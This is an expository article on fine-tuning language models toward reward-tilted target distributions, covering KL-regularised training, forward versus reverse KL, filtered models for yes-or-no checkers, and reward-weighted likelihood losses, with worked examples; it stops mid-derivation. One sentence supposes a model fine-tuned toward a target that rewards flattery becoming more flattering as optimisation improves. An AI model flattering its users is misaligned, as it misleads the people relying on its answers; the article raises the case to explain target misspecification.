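# Fine-tuning language models toward reweighted target distributions without reinforcement learning

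## Language models as distributions, and what reweighting them means

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and each answer a user receives is one draw from that distribution. Fine-tuning is further training that shifts those probabilities toward desired outputs. Much fine-tuning specifies these outputs indirectly, through example answers or a score that training aims to increase. Distribution-matching methods instead specify the whole target distribution and train the model to match it. The target is usually the original distribution with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the output's quality. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) used such targets to get code that compiles, summaries consistent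 with their source text, and output with less gender and religious bias. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) applied the same idea to protein and image generators as well as language models.

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. We write π0(y|x) for this probability under the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning, and πθ(y|x) for the probability under the fine-tuned model, where θ is the adjustable parameters. The product form makes it easy to draw an output and to compute the exact probability of any given output.

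### The tilted distribution

A reward r(x,y) is a number that grades output y as an answer to prompt x. It may come from a second network trained on human judgements, from a program that checks answers, or from a hand-written test. The tilted distribution combines it with the base model:

pβ(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The temperature β is a positive number that controls how much the reward changes the base model's distribution; a smaller β means a larger change. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible output y. Dividing by Z(x) makes the output probabilities for prompt x add up to one.

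Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. At β = 1 their unnormalised weights are 0.69, 0.30·e ≈ 0.82 and 0.01·e³ ≈ 0.20, so Z is about 1.71. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.69, 2.22 and 4.03, and Z is about 6.94.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

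The average reward rises from 0.33 under the base model to 0.83 at β = 1 and 2.06 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, C has 99 per cent of the probability. When β is very large, the distribution is nearly the same as the base model's.

The ratio of two outputs' probabilities is the base model's ratio times exp(difference in reward/β), because Z(x) cancels. The base model makes B 30 times as likely as C, but C's reward is 2 higher, so C overtakes B once exp(2/β) exceeds 30, which happens when β falls below about 0.59. Adding 10 to all three rewards would leave the distribution unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. Doubling all the rewards, however, has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

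The base model still influences the target distribution, because tilting multiplies the base model's probabilities. If C's base probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference added to A's, the target at β = 0.5 would give C a probability of about 1.4 per cent, despite its reward of 3.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the tilt as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Without the base model, maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, which in the example means answering C every time. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward measured quality perfectly.

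Some goals concern the whole distribution rather than any single output, such as making half of the people mentioned in generated biographies women. This goal can't be expressed directly as a grade for each biography. The usual method is to find the distribution closest to the base model among those with the required averages. The result is again a tilt of the base model, with a reward built from the statistics in question. In the three-output example, if C must appear 10 per cent of the time, the solution multiplies C's weight by 11 and renormalises, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10. The ratio of A to B stays the same.

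When the reward is a yes-or-no check instead of a graded score, a natural target is the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing the check. If the check accepts B and C but rejects A, the filtered model gives B a probability of 0.97 and C a probability of 0.03. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts from a target of this sort for theorem proving, where a computer can check each proof.

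### Scoring is easy, sampling is hard

Anyone with the base model and the reward can compute π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) for a given output, which is its tilted probability up to the constant Z(x). Z(x) can't be computed exactly for real models because it sums over every possible output, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 outputs of only 20 tokens. It can be estimated from samples, but Rafailov and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation.

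Sampling from pβ is also difficult because its next-token probabilities are not directly available. To draw the first token, one would multiply the base model's probability for each candidate by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations. The reward is defined only for finished outputs, so choosing each later token would also require considering every way the output could end.

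Indirect sampling works, but it requires extra draws from the base model. Rejection sampling draws an output from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-output example, this takes about 12 draws per kept output at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.5. The extra draws are needed for every new answer, which is a good reason to train a new model once and then sample from it.

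Training a new model involves choosing a target distribution and a method of fitting the model to it. Go and colleagues classify existing methods by these two choices. Korbak, Perez and Buckley make the same division and draw the practical lesson that fine-tuning can go wrong in two ways. The target may not express what people wanted, or training may fail to reach a good target. A model that flatters its users after fine-tuning might have been fitted accurately to a target that favours flattery, in which case better optimisation will make the flattery worse.

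### Forward and reverse KL

Fitting needs a measure of how far the model is from the target. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. It comes out differently depending on which distribution does the averaging. With p for the target and the prompt left out of the notation:

Forward KL: KL(p||πθ) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/πθ(y))

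Reverse KL: KL(πθ||p) = Σ πθ(y) · log(πθ(y)/p(y))

Forward KL averages over the target, so it becomes large when the model gives little probability to outputs the target contains. Reverse KL averages over the model, so it becomes large when the model produces outputs the target lacks. Both are zero exactly when the two distributions are the same.

A small example shows how they can disagree. Suppose the target assigns probability 0.495 to each of two good answers, Left and Right, and 0.01 to a muddled compromise, Middle. Suppose also that only two models are available and neither matches the target.

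| Model (Left, Middle, Right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The spread-out model is better by forward KL, although it gives the muddled answer a third of the time, while the concentrated model is better by reverse KL, although it almost never answers Right. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) fits a single bell curve to an equal mixture of two in a continuous version of this comparison. The best fit by forward KL has the same mean and variance as the whole mixture, which puts its center in the trough between the peaks. Reverse KL has two local optima, one near each peak. This is why forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak of the distribution.

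The labels describe only what happens when the model cannot match the target; if it can, both divergences have the same minimum. The target itself may also have little diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that weak regularisation, meaning a small β, tends to produce targets with a single dominant mode. The three-output target at β = 0.25 is an example, since a model that matches it perfectly answers C 99 times in 100, whichever divergence is used.

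"Covering" also refers only to the target, which may not include everything the base model could do. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers, which minimises forward KL from the distribution of the examples (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*). If the examples contain only the new task, forward KL gives no reason to preserve old skills. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this case with a picture in which forward KL pulls probability away from an "old" mode, while reverse KL moves only the "new" one. A tilted target is safer because it is a reweighting of the base model's own distribution.

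Reverse KL needs samples from the current model, which are easy to get, whereas forward KL needs samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from the target intractable and proposes an approximation within groups of sampled outputs. A common workaround is to sample from the base model and weight each output by exp(r/β), but this works only if the samples include the good outputs. In the three-output example, 50 draws from the base model have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no C, and a batch without C would estimate Z as about 2.9 instead of 6.94.

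### PPO, GRPO and DPO

The usual points of comparison include PPO and GRPO, which are reinforcement-learning algorithms. The model generates outputs, receives rewards for them, and shifts probability toward those that earned higher rewards. For language models, these algorithms commonly maximise expected reward minus β times KL(πθ||π0), an objective called KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Its exact optimum is the tilted distribution.

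*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between sampling a batch of outputs and taking several rounds of gradient steps on it. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probability so that pushing the ratio beyond a narrow band around 1 does not improve the training objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged a normalised score of 0.82 at its best setting, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

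GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the others in its group, so it doesn't need PPO's critic. The critic is a second network, typically as large as the model, that estimates expected reward. The version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty toward a reference model, though some later variants drop the penalty.

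DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. Rafailov and colleagues write the reward in terms of log(πθ/π0), so Z(x) cancels in the difference between the two answers' rewards, leaving an ordinary classification loss. The model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

### What "without reinforcement learning" means

"Without reinforcement learning" has more than one meaning in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues apply it to DPO because DPO needs no separate reward model and no loop of sampling and reward. For distribution matching, the phrase fits better if it means training toward a stated target with a supervised, penalty or regression loss. A supervised loss raises the log-probability of given outputs, often with weights. A penalty loss penalizes the model for missing the desired statistics. A regression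 loss fits log(πθ/π0) to its value at the target, r/β − log Z.

That definition doesn't specify where the samples come from, and in code some of these methods look very much like reinforcement learning. The basic policy gradient samples outputs from the current model, multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by its reward, and averages the results. Smith and colleagues' two losses also use fresh outputs from the current model at every step. Their reward loss uses the same estimator, and their relax loss, which combines a squared penalty on the statistics with a KL term, uses a closely related one. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that distributional policy gradients, a method for minimising forward KL, has exactly the policy-gradient form, with the reward replaced by P(y)/πθ(y),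 where P is the target before division by Z. Go and colleagues extend this result to a family of divergences.

Training with the ratio P/πθ and training with plain rewards converge to different distributions. If training at β = 0.5 has brought the three-output model exactly to its target, the ratio is 6.94 for A, B and C. Because the ratios are equal, the updates cancel on average, so the expected update is zero. If the plain rewards 0, 1 and 3 replace the ratios in the same formula, the expected update still moves probability toward C, and keeps doing so until C has all of it.

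The objective does not always distinguish reinforcement learning from distribution matching. KL-regularised reinforcement learning has an implicit target distribution, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends viewing it primarily as distribution matching. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their reward loss coincides with the objective of reward fine-tuning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley want to stop calling it reinforcement learning altogether. They argue that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty degenerates, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well, so the divergence must account for the success. This is a strong argument against maximising reward with no penalty, but a weaker one for renaming the penalised kind, since the two descriptions of that objective are mathematically equivalent.

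*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) presents its method as reinforcement learning, even though it trains the model with cross-entropy, the ordinary supervised loss. It samples a group of outputs, builds a tilted target over that group, and fits the model to that target. The procedure then repeats from the updated model, so the target changes during training. Huang and colleagues classify methods mainly by whether the target changes in this way. In their scheme, supervised fine-tuning has a fixed target, while plain reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong answers has a target made from the current model's own correct outputs. This distinction may be more useful than whether a method is called reinforcement learning, because sampling error in one round can alter the next round's target when the target depends on the current model.

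### Origins

The tilt is much older than language models. Smith and colleagues trace it to the maximum entropy problem of Jaynes (1957), Kullback (1959) and Csiszár (1975), which is to find the distribution closest in KL divergence to a given one among all those with prescribed averages. Under mild conditions, the solution is an exponential tilt. The practice of reweighting outputs and then fitting a model to them has a separate history, which Kaddour traces to Dayan and Hinton (1997). They applied expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting data and refitting a model, to problems with rewards. Peters and Schaal (2007) similarly used reward-weighted regression to control robots. Both papers have "reinforcement learning" in their titles. For language models, Khalifa and colleagues (2021) combined the two ideas by defining the target through constraints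 on the base model and then training a new model to approximate it by forward KL.

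## Theory: which distribution each objective aims at

The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Why the tilt is the optimum

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let q be any distribution over outputs, and write E_q for an average over outputs drawn from q. The objective is

J(q) = E_q[r] − β·KL(q||π0)

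Now take the reverse KL from q to the tilt and substitute the definition pβ = π0·exp(r/β)/Z:

KL(q||pβ) = E_q[log q − log pβ]

= E_q[log q − log π0 − r/β + log Z]

= KL(q||π0) − E_q[r]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(q)/β

Rearranging gives

J(q) = β·[log Z − KL(q||pβ)]

The term log Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same. So J is largest only at q = pβ, where its value is β·log Z. Dymetman proves the result this way, assuming that the base model gives every output some probability and that the reward has an upper bound, which keeps Z finite.

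The three-output example from the previous section, with base probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3, gives these numbers at β = 0.5:

| Distribution | Expected reward | KL from base model | Objective J | KL to the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| Always C | 3.00 | 4.61 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Tilt | 2.06 | 2.19 | 0.97 | 0 |

Always answering C gives the highest reward but also has a penalty of 2.30. In every row, J equals 0.5 × (log Z − the last column), where log Z is about 1.94.

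Because the identity holds for every q, the model with the higher J is closer to pβ in reverse KL, even when neither model is optimal. If a network cannot represent pβ, maximising J therefore selects the model it can represent that is closest to pβ in reverse KL. The choice of objective determines both the target and the divergence.

Dymetman (2026) recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) found the same exponential form in control theory, and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

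### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues derive the same objective from Bayes' rule. They introduce a yes-or-no event O, "this output is optimal", and define its probability given an output y as exp(r(y)). That is a valid probability only if r is never positive. For a reward with an upper bound this is no real restriction, since subtracting a constant leaves the tilt unchanged, and dividing the reward by β beforehand takes care of the temperature. Bayes' rule then gives

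p(y | O) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)) / p(O)

This is the tilt, with p(O) as the partition function. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, subtracting 3 from each reward and dividing by 0.5 gives −6, −4 and 0. Exponentiating these values gives the probabilities of O given A, B and C, which are 0.0025, 0.018 and 1. Averaged over the base model, the probability of O is 0.017, or one in 58. The rejection sampler in the previous section, which in effect conditions on O, accepts samples at this rate.

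The training objective appears when one tries to estimate log p(O) using some other distribution q:

log p(O) = log E_q[exp(r)·π0/q] ≥ E_q[r + log π0 − log q] = E_q[r] − KL(q||π0)

The inequality is Jensen's, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is J at β = 1, and by the identity above it falls short of log p(O) by exactly KL(q||pβ). Approximating a posterior by raising a lower bound of this kind is called variational inference.

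On this reading, the KL penalty supplies the prior, so removing it changes the target distribution. The reading is most literal when the reward is a log-probability. If r(y) is the log of a classifier's probability that y is inoffensive, the tilted distribution at β = 1 is the base model conditioned on inoffensiveness as that classifier judges it. At β = 0.5, the classifier's probability is squared, as if two independent classifiers had both approved the text.

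The argument is weaker for other rewards. The event O is defined only by the reward, so Bayes' rule gives no independent reason to exponentiate a helpfulness score. Korbak and colleagues call exponentiation the standard approach and note that others exist. They also concede that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

### The ratio of two outputs

Because Z cancels, the ratio formula from the previous section becomes, in logarithms,

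log[pβ(y1)/pβ(y2)] = log[π0(y1)/π0(y2)] + (r(y1) − r(y2))/β

The ratio of these two outputs' probabilities under the target doesn't depend on any other output. Before training a model, GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to work out what target a given setting implies.

Suppose the base model assigns two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the target distribution makes the higher-reward output e^100 times as likely, or roughly 10^43. A reward difference of 0.1 may be well within the noise of a learned reward.

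If the two rewards are equal instead, the second term is zero and the target keeps the base model's ratio at every β, however small. For example, if the base model gives a correct but unusual solution 1/15 the probability of the standard one, so does the target.

When rewards and base probabilities both differ, exactly one temperature can make the two outputs tie:

β = (r(y2) − r(y1)) / (log π0(y1) − log π0(y2))

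This β is positive, and so usable as a temperature, when the output with the higher reward is less likely under the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a small simulation with two good regions, whose rewards were 0.75 and 1.0 and whose base log-probabilities were about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula gives a tie at β ≈ 0.132, and the more likely region under the trained distribution did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

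### Starting from desired averages

The previous section also derived the tilt from desired averages, without a given reward. Let h(y) be a list of statistics of an output y, such as whether a biography is about a woman and whether it is about a scientist, and let h* be their desired averages. Among all distributions q with E_q[h] = h*, we want the one with the smallest KL(q||π0). Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) posed this problem for language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. In one of their examples, every output must be about sports and half must mention a female character.

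The solution is

p_α(y) = π0(y)·exp(α·h(y)) / Z(α)

where α holds one number per statistic, α·h is the weighted sum of the statistics, and Z(α) makes the probabilities add up to one. The numbers in α must make the average of h under p_α equal h*. The textbook proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but Dymetman shows that the non-negativity of KL is enough. Take any q with the right averages and split its divergence from the base model in two:

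KL(q||π0) = E_q[log(q/p_α)] + E_q[log(p_α/π0)]

The first term is KL(q||p_α). Inside the second, log(p_α/π0) equals α·h − log Z(α), which depends on the output only through h. Since q and p_α have the same average h, replacing E_q by an average over p_α changes nothing, and the second term equals KL(p_α||π0). Hence

KL(q||π0) = KL(q||p_α) + KL(p_α||π0)

The distribution p_α is closer to the base model than any other q that meets the requirements. The equation is known as a Pythagorean identity, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths.

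This argument assumes that a suitable α exists. Smith and colleagues' version of the theorem guarantees one when h* lies in the relative interior of the set of achievable averages. Some combinations of targets are impossible, such as 30 per cent of biographies being about women and 40 per cent about women scientists. For a single class, the condition requires a desired proportion strictly between 0 and 1. A target of 100 per cent lies on the boundary, and no finite α meets it. Khalifa and colleagues handle that case with a more general theorem, in which the solution first gives zero probability to every output that no acceptable distribution could contain and then tilts the rest. Finite values of α can approximate this solution arbitrarily closely.

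### Finding α

Applying the first line of the KL identity to p_α, for any α and any q with averages h*, gives

KL(q||p_α) = KL(q||π0) − [α·h* − log Z(α)]

The left side cannot be negative, so the bracket is a lower bound on how far any acceptable distribution must be from the base model. The dual problem is to make that bound as high as possible:

maximise g(α) = α·h* − log Z(α)

The gradient of log Z(α) is the average of h under p_α, so the gradient of g is h* minus that average, which is zero exactly when the average equals h*. The second derivative of log Z(α) is the variance of h under p_α (a covariance matrix if there are several statistics). Because this is never negative, g is concave and any peak is a global maximum. The peak is also unique unless some statistics are redundant, in which case several values of α describe the same distribution. The height of the peak is KL(p_α||π0),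 the smallest KL divergence from the base model among distributions whose average of h is h*. For a real language model, Z(α) can't be computed exactly, so in practice it is estimated using samples from the base model.

Consider a class of outputs with base probability 0.5 and desired probability 0.8. Here h is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else, so

g(α) = 0.8·α − log(0.5 + 0.5·e^α)

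Setting the derivative to zero gives e^α/(1 + e^α) = 0.8, so e^α = 4 and α = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Then Z(α) = 0.5 + 0.5·4 = 2.5. The solution multiplies the probability of every output in the class by 4/2.5 = 1.6 and every other probability by 1/2.5 = 0.4. The ratios between probabilities within the class don't change, nor do those outside it. The departure from the base model is g(log 4) ≈ 0.19.

When the reward is the only statistic, the reward route and the averages route lead to the same family of distributions, with α = 1/β. The first route sets β, which determines the average reward, while the second sets the average reward and solves for α. Each tilted distribution therefore has the lowest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution with the same average reward. In the three-output example, no distribution with an average reward of 2.06 has a KL divergence from the base model below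 2.19.

The derivatives of log Z also help with an observation that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by their Bayesian view. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL(πθ||π0) during training. For a weak tilt, the gain in average reward is about Var(r)/β and the KL divergence about Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the base model. Eliminating β gives

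gain ≈ √(2·Var(r)·KL)

The relation is exact if base-model rewards follow a normal distribution. It is only a partial explanation, because it compares the optima for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues followed models through training.

### Yes-or-no rewards and the filtered model

When a checker returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, any distribution over correct outputs alone has expected reward 1, whether it repeats one answer or includes all of them. Plain reward maximisation therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these distributions over another. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs whose base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, the first three of them correct. The filtered model keeps only the correct outputs and divides their probabilities by the base success rate, 0.50, which gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A model that always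 produces the first output also has expected reward 1.

Distance from the base model separates the two. For correct outputs, π0(y) equals A times the filtered model's probability, so every fully correct q satisfies

KL(q||π0) = KL(q||filtered model) + log(1/A)

The filtered model is therefore the closest fully correct distribution to the base model, at a distance of log(1/A). In the example, A is 0.5, so the distance is 0.69, compared with 2.30 for the model that repeats the first output.

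The KL penalty brings this preference into the objective. Under a yes-or-no reward Z is 1 − A + A·e^(1/β), and the tilt gives outputs these probabilities:

correct outputs: π0(y)·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β))

incorrect outputs: π0(y) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β))

As β goes to 0, e^(1/β) grows without limit, so the first expression tends to the filtered model's probability, π0(y)/A, and the second tends to 0. Kruszewski and colleagues proved this convergence for each output and also in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here the total variation distance equals the tilt's remaining failure rate.

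Dymetman adds a result for forward KL. Write μ for the success rate of the tilt. On correct outputs the tilt is the filtered model multiplied by μ, so the log-ratio of the filtered model to the tilt is the constant log(1/μ), and

KL(filtered model||pβ) = log(1/μ)

This is about 0.105 when μ is 0.9, and it goes to 0 as μ goes to 1.

The reverse divergence, KL(pβ||filtered model), is infinite at every positive β. It averages the log-ratio over pβ, which still gives each incorrect output a little probability, while the filtered model, in the denominator, gives those outputs zero. The divergence is therefore infinite whether the failure rate is one in a billion or one half. Forward KL is finite because it averages over the filtered model, which contains no incorrect outputs.

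This difference limits what one can train toward. A standard language model gives every token sequence some probability, including those the filter excludes, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for better and worse models alike, whatever their parameters. Forward KL from the filtered model is finite, and Khalifa and colleagues trained with it. Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences, a family that runs from forward to reverse KL (this α is unrelated to the tilt parameter above).

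KL-regularised reinforcement learning can approach the filtered model only by lowering β, which also shrinks that model's advantage in the objective over narrower models. In the five-output example, the filtered model scores β·log 5 higher than the model that repeats the first output. At β = 0.01 that is 0.016, less than the reward lost when two outputs in a hundred fail. An optimiser that can reach any distribution would still converge to the filtered model as β approaches zero, but training a network that cannot represent that model may produce a much narrower distribution.

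### Choosing β by its success rate

Under the tilt, the ratio of correct to incorrect outputs is the base model's ratio multiplied by e^(1/β):

μ/(1 − μ) = e^(1/β) · A/(1 − A)

Taking logarithms, and writing logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)), gives

1/β = logit(μ) − logit(A)

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same equation another way, by reducing the problem to a choice of success rate and setting a derivative to zero. The class example above is also an instance of this equation, since logit(0.8) − logit(0.5) = log 4.

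For a base success rate of 0.1 and a target of 0.9, 1/β is log 9 + log 9 = log 81 ≈ 4.39, so β is about 0.23. The table shows how much β depends on the base model.

| Base success rate A | β needed for μ = 0.9 | μ if β = 1/log 81 ≈ 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | infinite (no tilt) | 0.999 |

Dymetman concludes that μ is the more interpretable setting, and that holding β constant across base models mixes up the strength of the base model with how demanding the target is. Using μ requires an estimate of A, which Dymetman suggests getting by running the checker on a batch of base-model outputs.

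The same confusion arises within a single training run because A differs between prompts. At β = 1/log 81, the target success rate is nearly 99 per cent for a problem that the base model solves half the time, but only 7.5 per cent for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. A model that still fails on the harder problem more than nine times in ten may therefore have reached its target exactly.

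### What a forward-KL penalty aims at

Some methods replace the penalty KL(q||π0) with KL(π0||q), often in the hope of keeping more of the base model's variety. The new objective is

J_fwd(q) = E_q[r] − β·KL(π0||q)

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive its optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Apart from a constant, the expression to maximise is

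Σ q(y)·r(y) + β·Σ π0(y)·log q(y) − λ·(Σ q(y) − 1)

Its derivative with respect to q(y) is r(y) + β·π0(y)/q(y) − λ. Setting that to zero gives

q(y) = β·π0(y) / (λ − r(y))

Probabilities must be positive, so λ must exceed the highest reward. As λ rises from there, the sum of the q(y) falls steadily from infinity toward zero, so it equals one at a single value of λ, which has no general closed formula. The derivation assumes that the base model gives the best outputs some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if a top-scoring output has a base probability of zero, the optimum under the forward penalty can still include it, whereas the usual penalty would be infinite.

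The reward now enters through a reciprocal instead of an exponential. In the three-output example the two penalties have these optima:

| β | Usual penalty (A, B, C) | Forward-KL penalty (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.404, 0.478, 0.118 | 0.229, 0.149, 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.099, 0.319, 0.581 | 0.115, 0.075, 0.810 |
| 0.25 | 0.0004, 0.010, 0.990 | 0.057, 0.037, 0.905 |

At β = 1, the forward penalty, which supposedly preserves variety, puts five times as much probability on C as the exponential tilt does. At that β, the tilt can raise C's weight relative to A's by a factor of at most e³ ≈ 20, while the forward penalty's reciprocal weight grows without limit as λ approaches C's reward. At β = 0.25, the tilt puts more probability on C, and the forward penalty leaves far more on A.

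*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, under the forward penalty, all options other than the best have total probability at most β·(1 − π0(best))/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the next. As β approaches 0, the targets under the forward penalty and the tilt both concentrate on the top reward, but this bound shrinks in proportion to β, whereas the same probability under the tilt shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

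The ratio of A's probability to B's also now depends on λ, and through λ on C's reward, so it can't be computed from A and B alone. The optimum is an exponential tilt by a transformed reward, −β·log(λ − r), rather than by r itself. Zhang and Ba prove that this transformation preserves the order of the rewards and stretches the differences among the highest rewards. They also give the optima for other penalties. With a Pearson χ² penalty, for example, the factor multiplying π0 is linear in the reward.

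With yes-or-no rewards, both penalties multiply the probabilities of all correct outputs by one factor and those of all incorrect outputs by another. At the same success rate they therefore have the same optimum, and only the value of β differs. Solving the forward-penalty equation for two reward levels gives β = μ(1 − μ)/(μ − A). For A = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, β is about 0.11, half the value required with the usual penalty.

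A forward-KL penalty also differs from forward-KL training toward the tilt. The penalty measures distance from the base model and changes the target, while minimising KL(pβ||πθ) keeps pβ as the target and changes only how training approaches it. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of the penalised objective J_fwd is not the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed distribution, so intuitions about mass-covering do not apply to it.

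The difference matters for GRPO, which the literature describes in two conflicting ways. Dymetman treats GRPO as optimising the usual objective, with its reverse-KL penalty. Zhang and Ba analyse the estimator GRPO uses for the penalty and find that its expected value is the reverse KL, but its expected gradient is that of the forward KL. Training follows the gradient, so their account better describes what the penalty does. GRPO also applies the penalty to each token separately, ignoring the token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so neither formula for whole outputs describes GRPO's optimum exactly.

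## Theory: losses that weight examples by reward

The usual way to minimise forward KL without samples from pβ is to weight samples from the base model by exp(r/β). The resulting loss, reward-weighted likelihood, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight on each example.

### From forward KL to a weighted loss

For a fixed prompt x, the forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(pβ||πθ) = E_pβ[log pβ(y|x)] − E_pβ[log πθ(y|x)]

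Only the second part depends on θ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to outputs drawn from pβ. Multiplying and dividing by π0 turns this into an average over the base model:

E_pβ[log πθ] = E_π0[(pβ/π0)·log πθ] = E_π0[(exp(r/β)/Z(x))·log πθ]

This technique is importance sampling, and the distribution that supplies the samples (here π0) is the proposal. Averaging over prompts and changing the sign gives the loss:

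L(θ) = −E_x E_π0[w(x,y)·log πθ(y|x)], with w(x,y) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)

*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this loss and calls the method variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR). In the three-output example at β = 0.5, the weights for A, B and C are 0.14, 1.06 and 58. The weights are never negative, which Du and colleagues consider an advantage over methods that push down disliked answers, because a loss with a negative weight can fall without limit as the answer's probability goes to zero.

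The derivation assumes that the answers come from the base model. If they come from another distribution μ, the same loss fits the model to μ(y|x)·exp(r/β), renormalised. Du and colleagues trained on existing preference datasets, so their target is closer to a reweighted version of the dataset's distribution than of the base model's.

### Handling the partition function

The simplest way to deal with Z(x) is to leave it out. For a single prompt this only rescales the loss. Across prompts, it multiplies each prompt's divergence by Z(x):

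−E_x E_π0[exp(r/β)·log πθ] = E_x[Z(x)·KL(pβ||πθ)] + constant

A model that can match every prompt's target still has the same optimum. When capacity or training time is limited, prompts with a large Z(x) dominate the fit. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.5, Z is 6.75 for a prompt that the base model gets right 90 per cent of the time and 1.64 for one it gets right 10 per cent of the time, so the easier prompt counts about four times as much. Learned rewards can make this much worse, because their zero point may differ between prompts. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt leaves its target unchanged, but at β = 1 it multiplies that prompt's weight in the loss by about 22,000.

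Another option is to draw K answers per prompt and divide each answer's exp(r/β) by the sum over all K. The weights for each prompt then add up to one, and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change them. However, this biases training toward the base model. With K = 1, the only weight is 1 whatever the reward, so training imitates the base model. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, the target gives C a probability of 58 per cent, but the model that minimises the loss with K = 8 answers C only 7 per cent of the time. With K = 100, this rises to 42 per cent. The bias is large at K = 8 because most groups of eight contain no C, and in those groups A and B share all the weight. Estimating Z(x) from a separate set of answers avoids this bias, because any error then multiplies all the weights for that prompt by the same factor.

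VAR avoids the extra sampling by reusing the other answers in the training batch, even though they were written for different prompts. For a batch of B pairs (x_j, y_j), the estimate is

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B)·Σ_j exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β)·π0(y_j|x_i)

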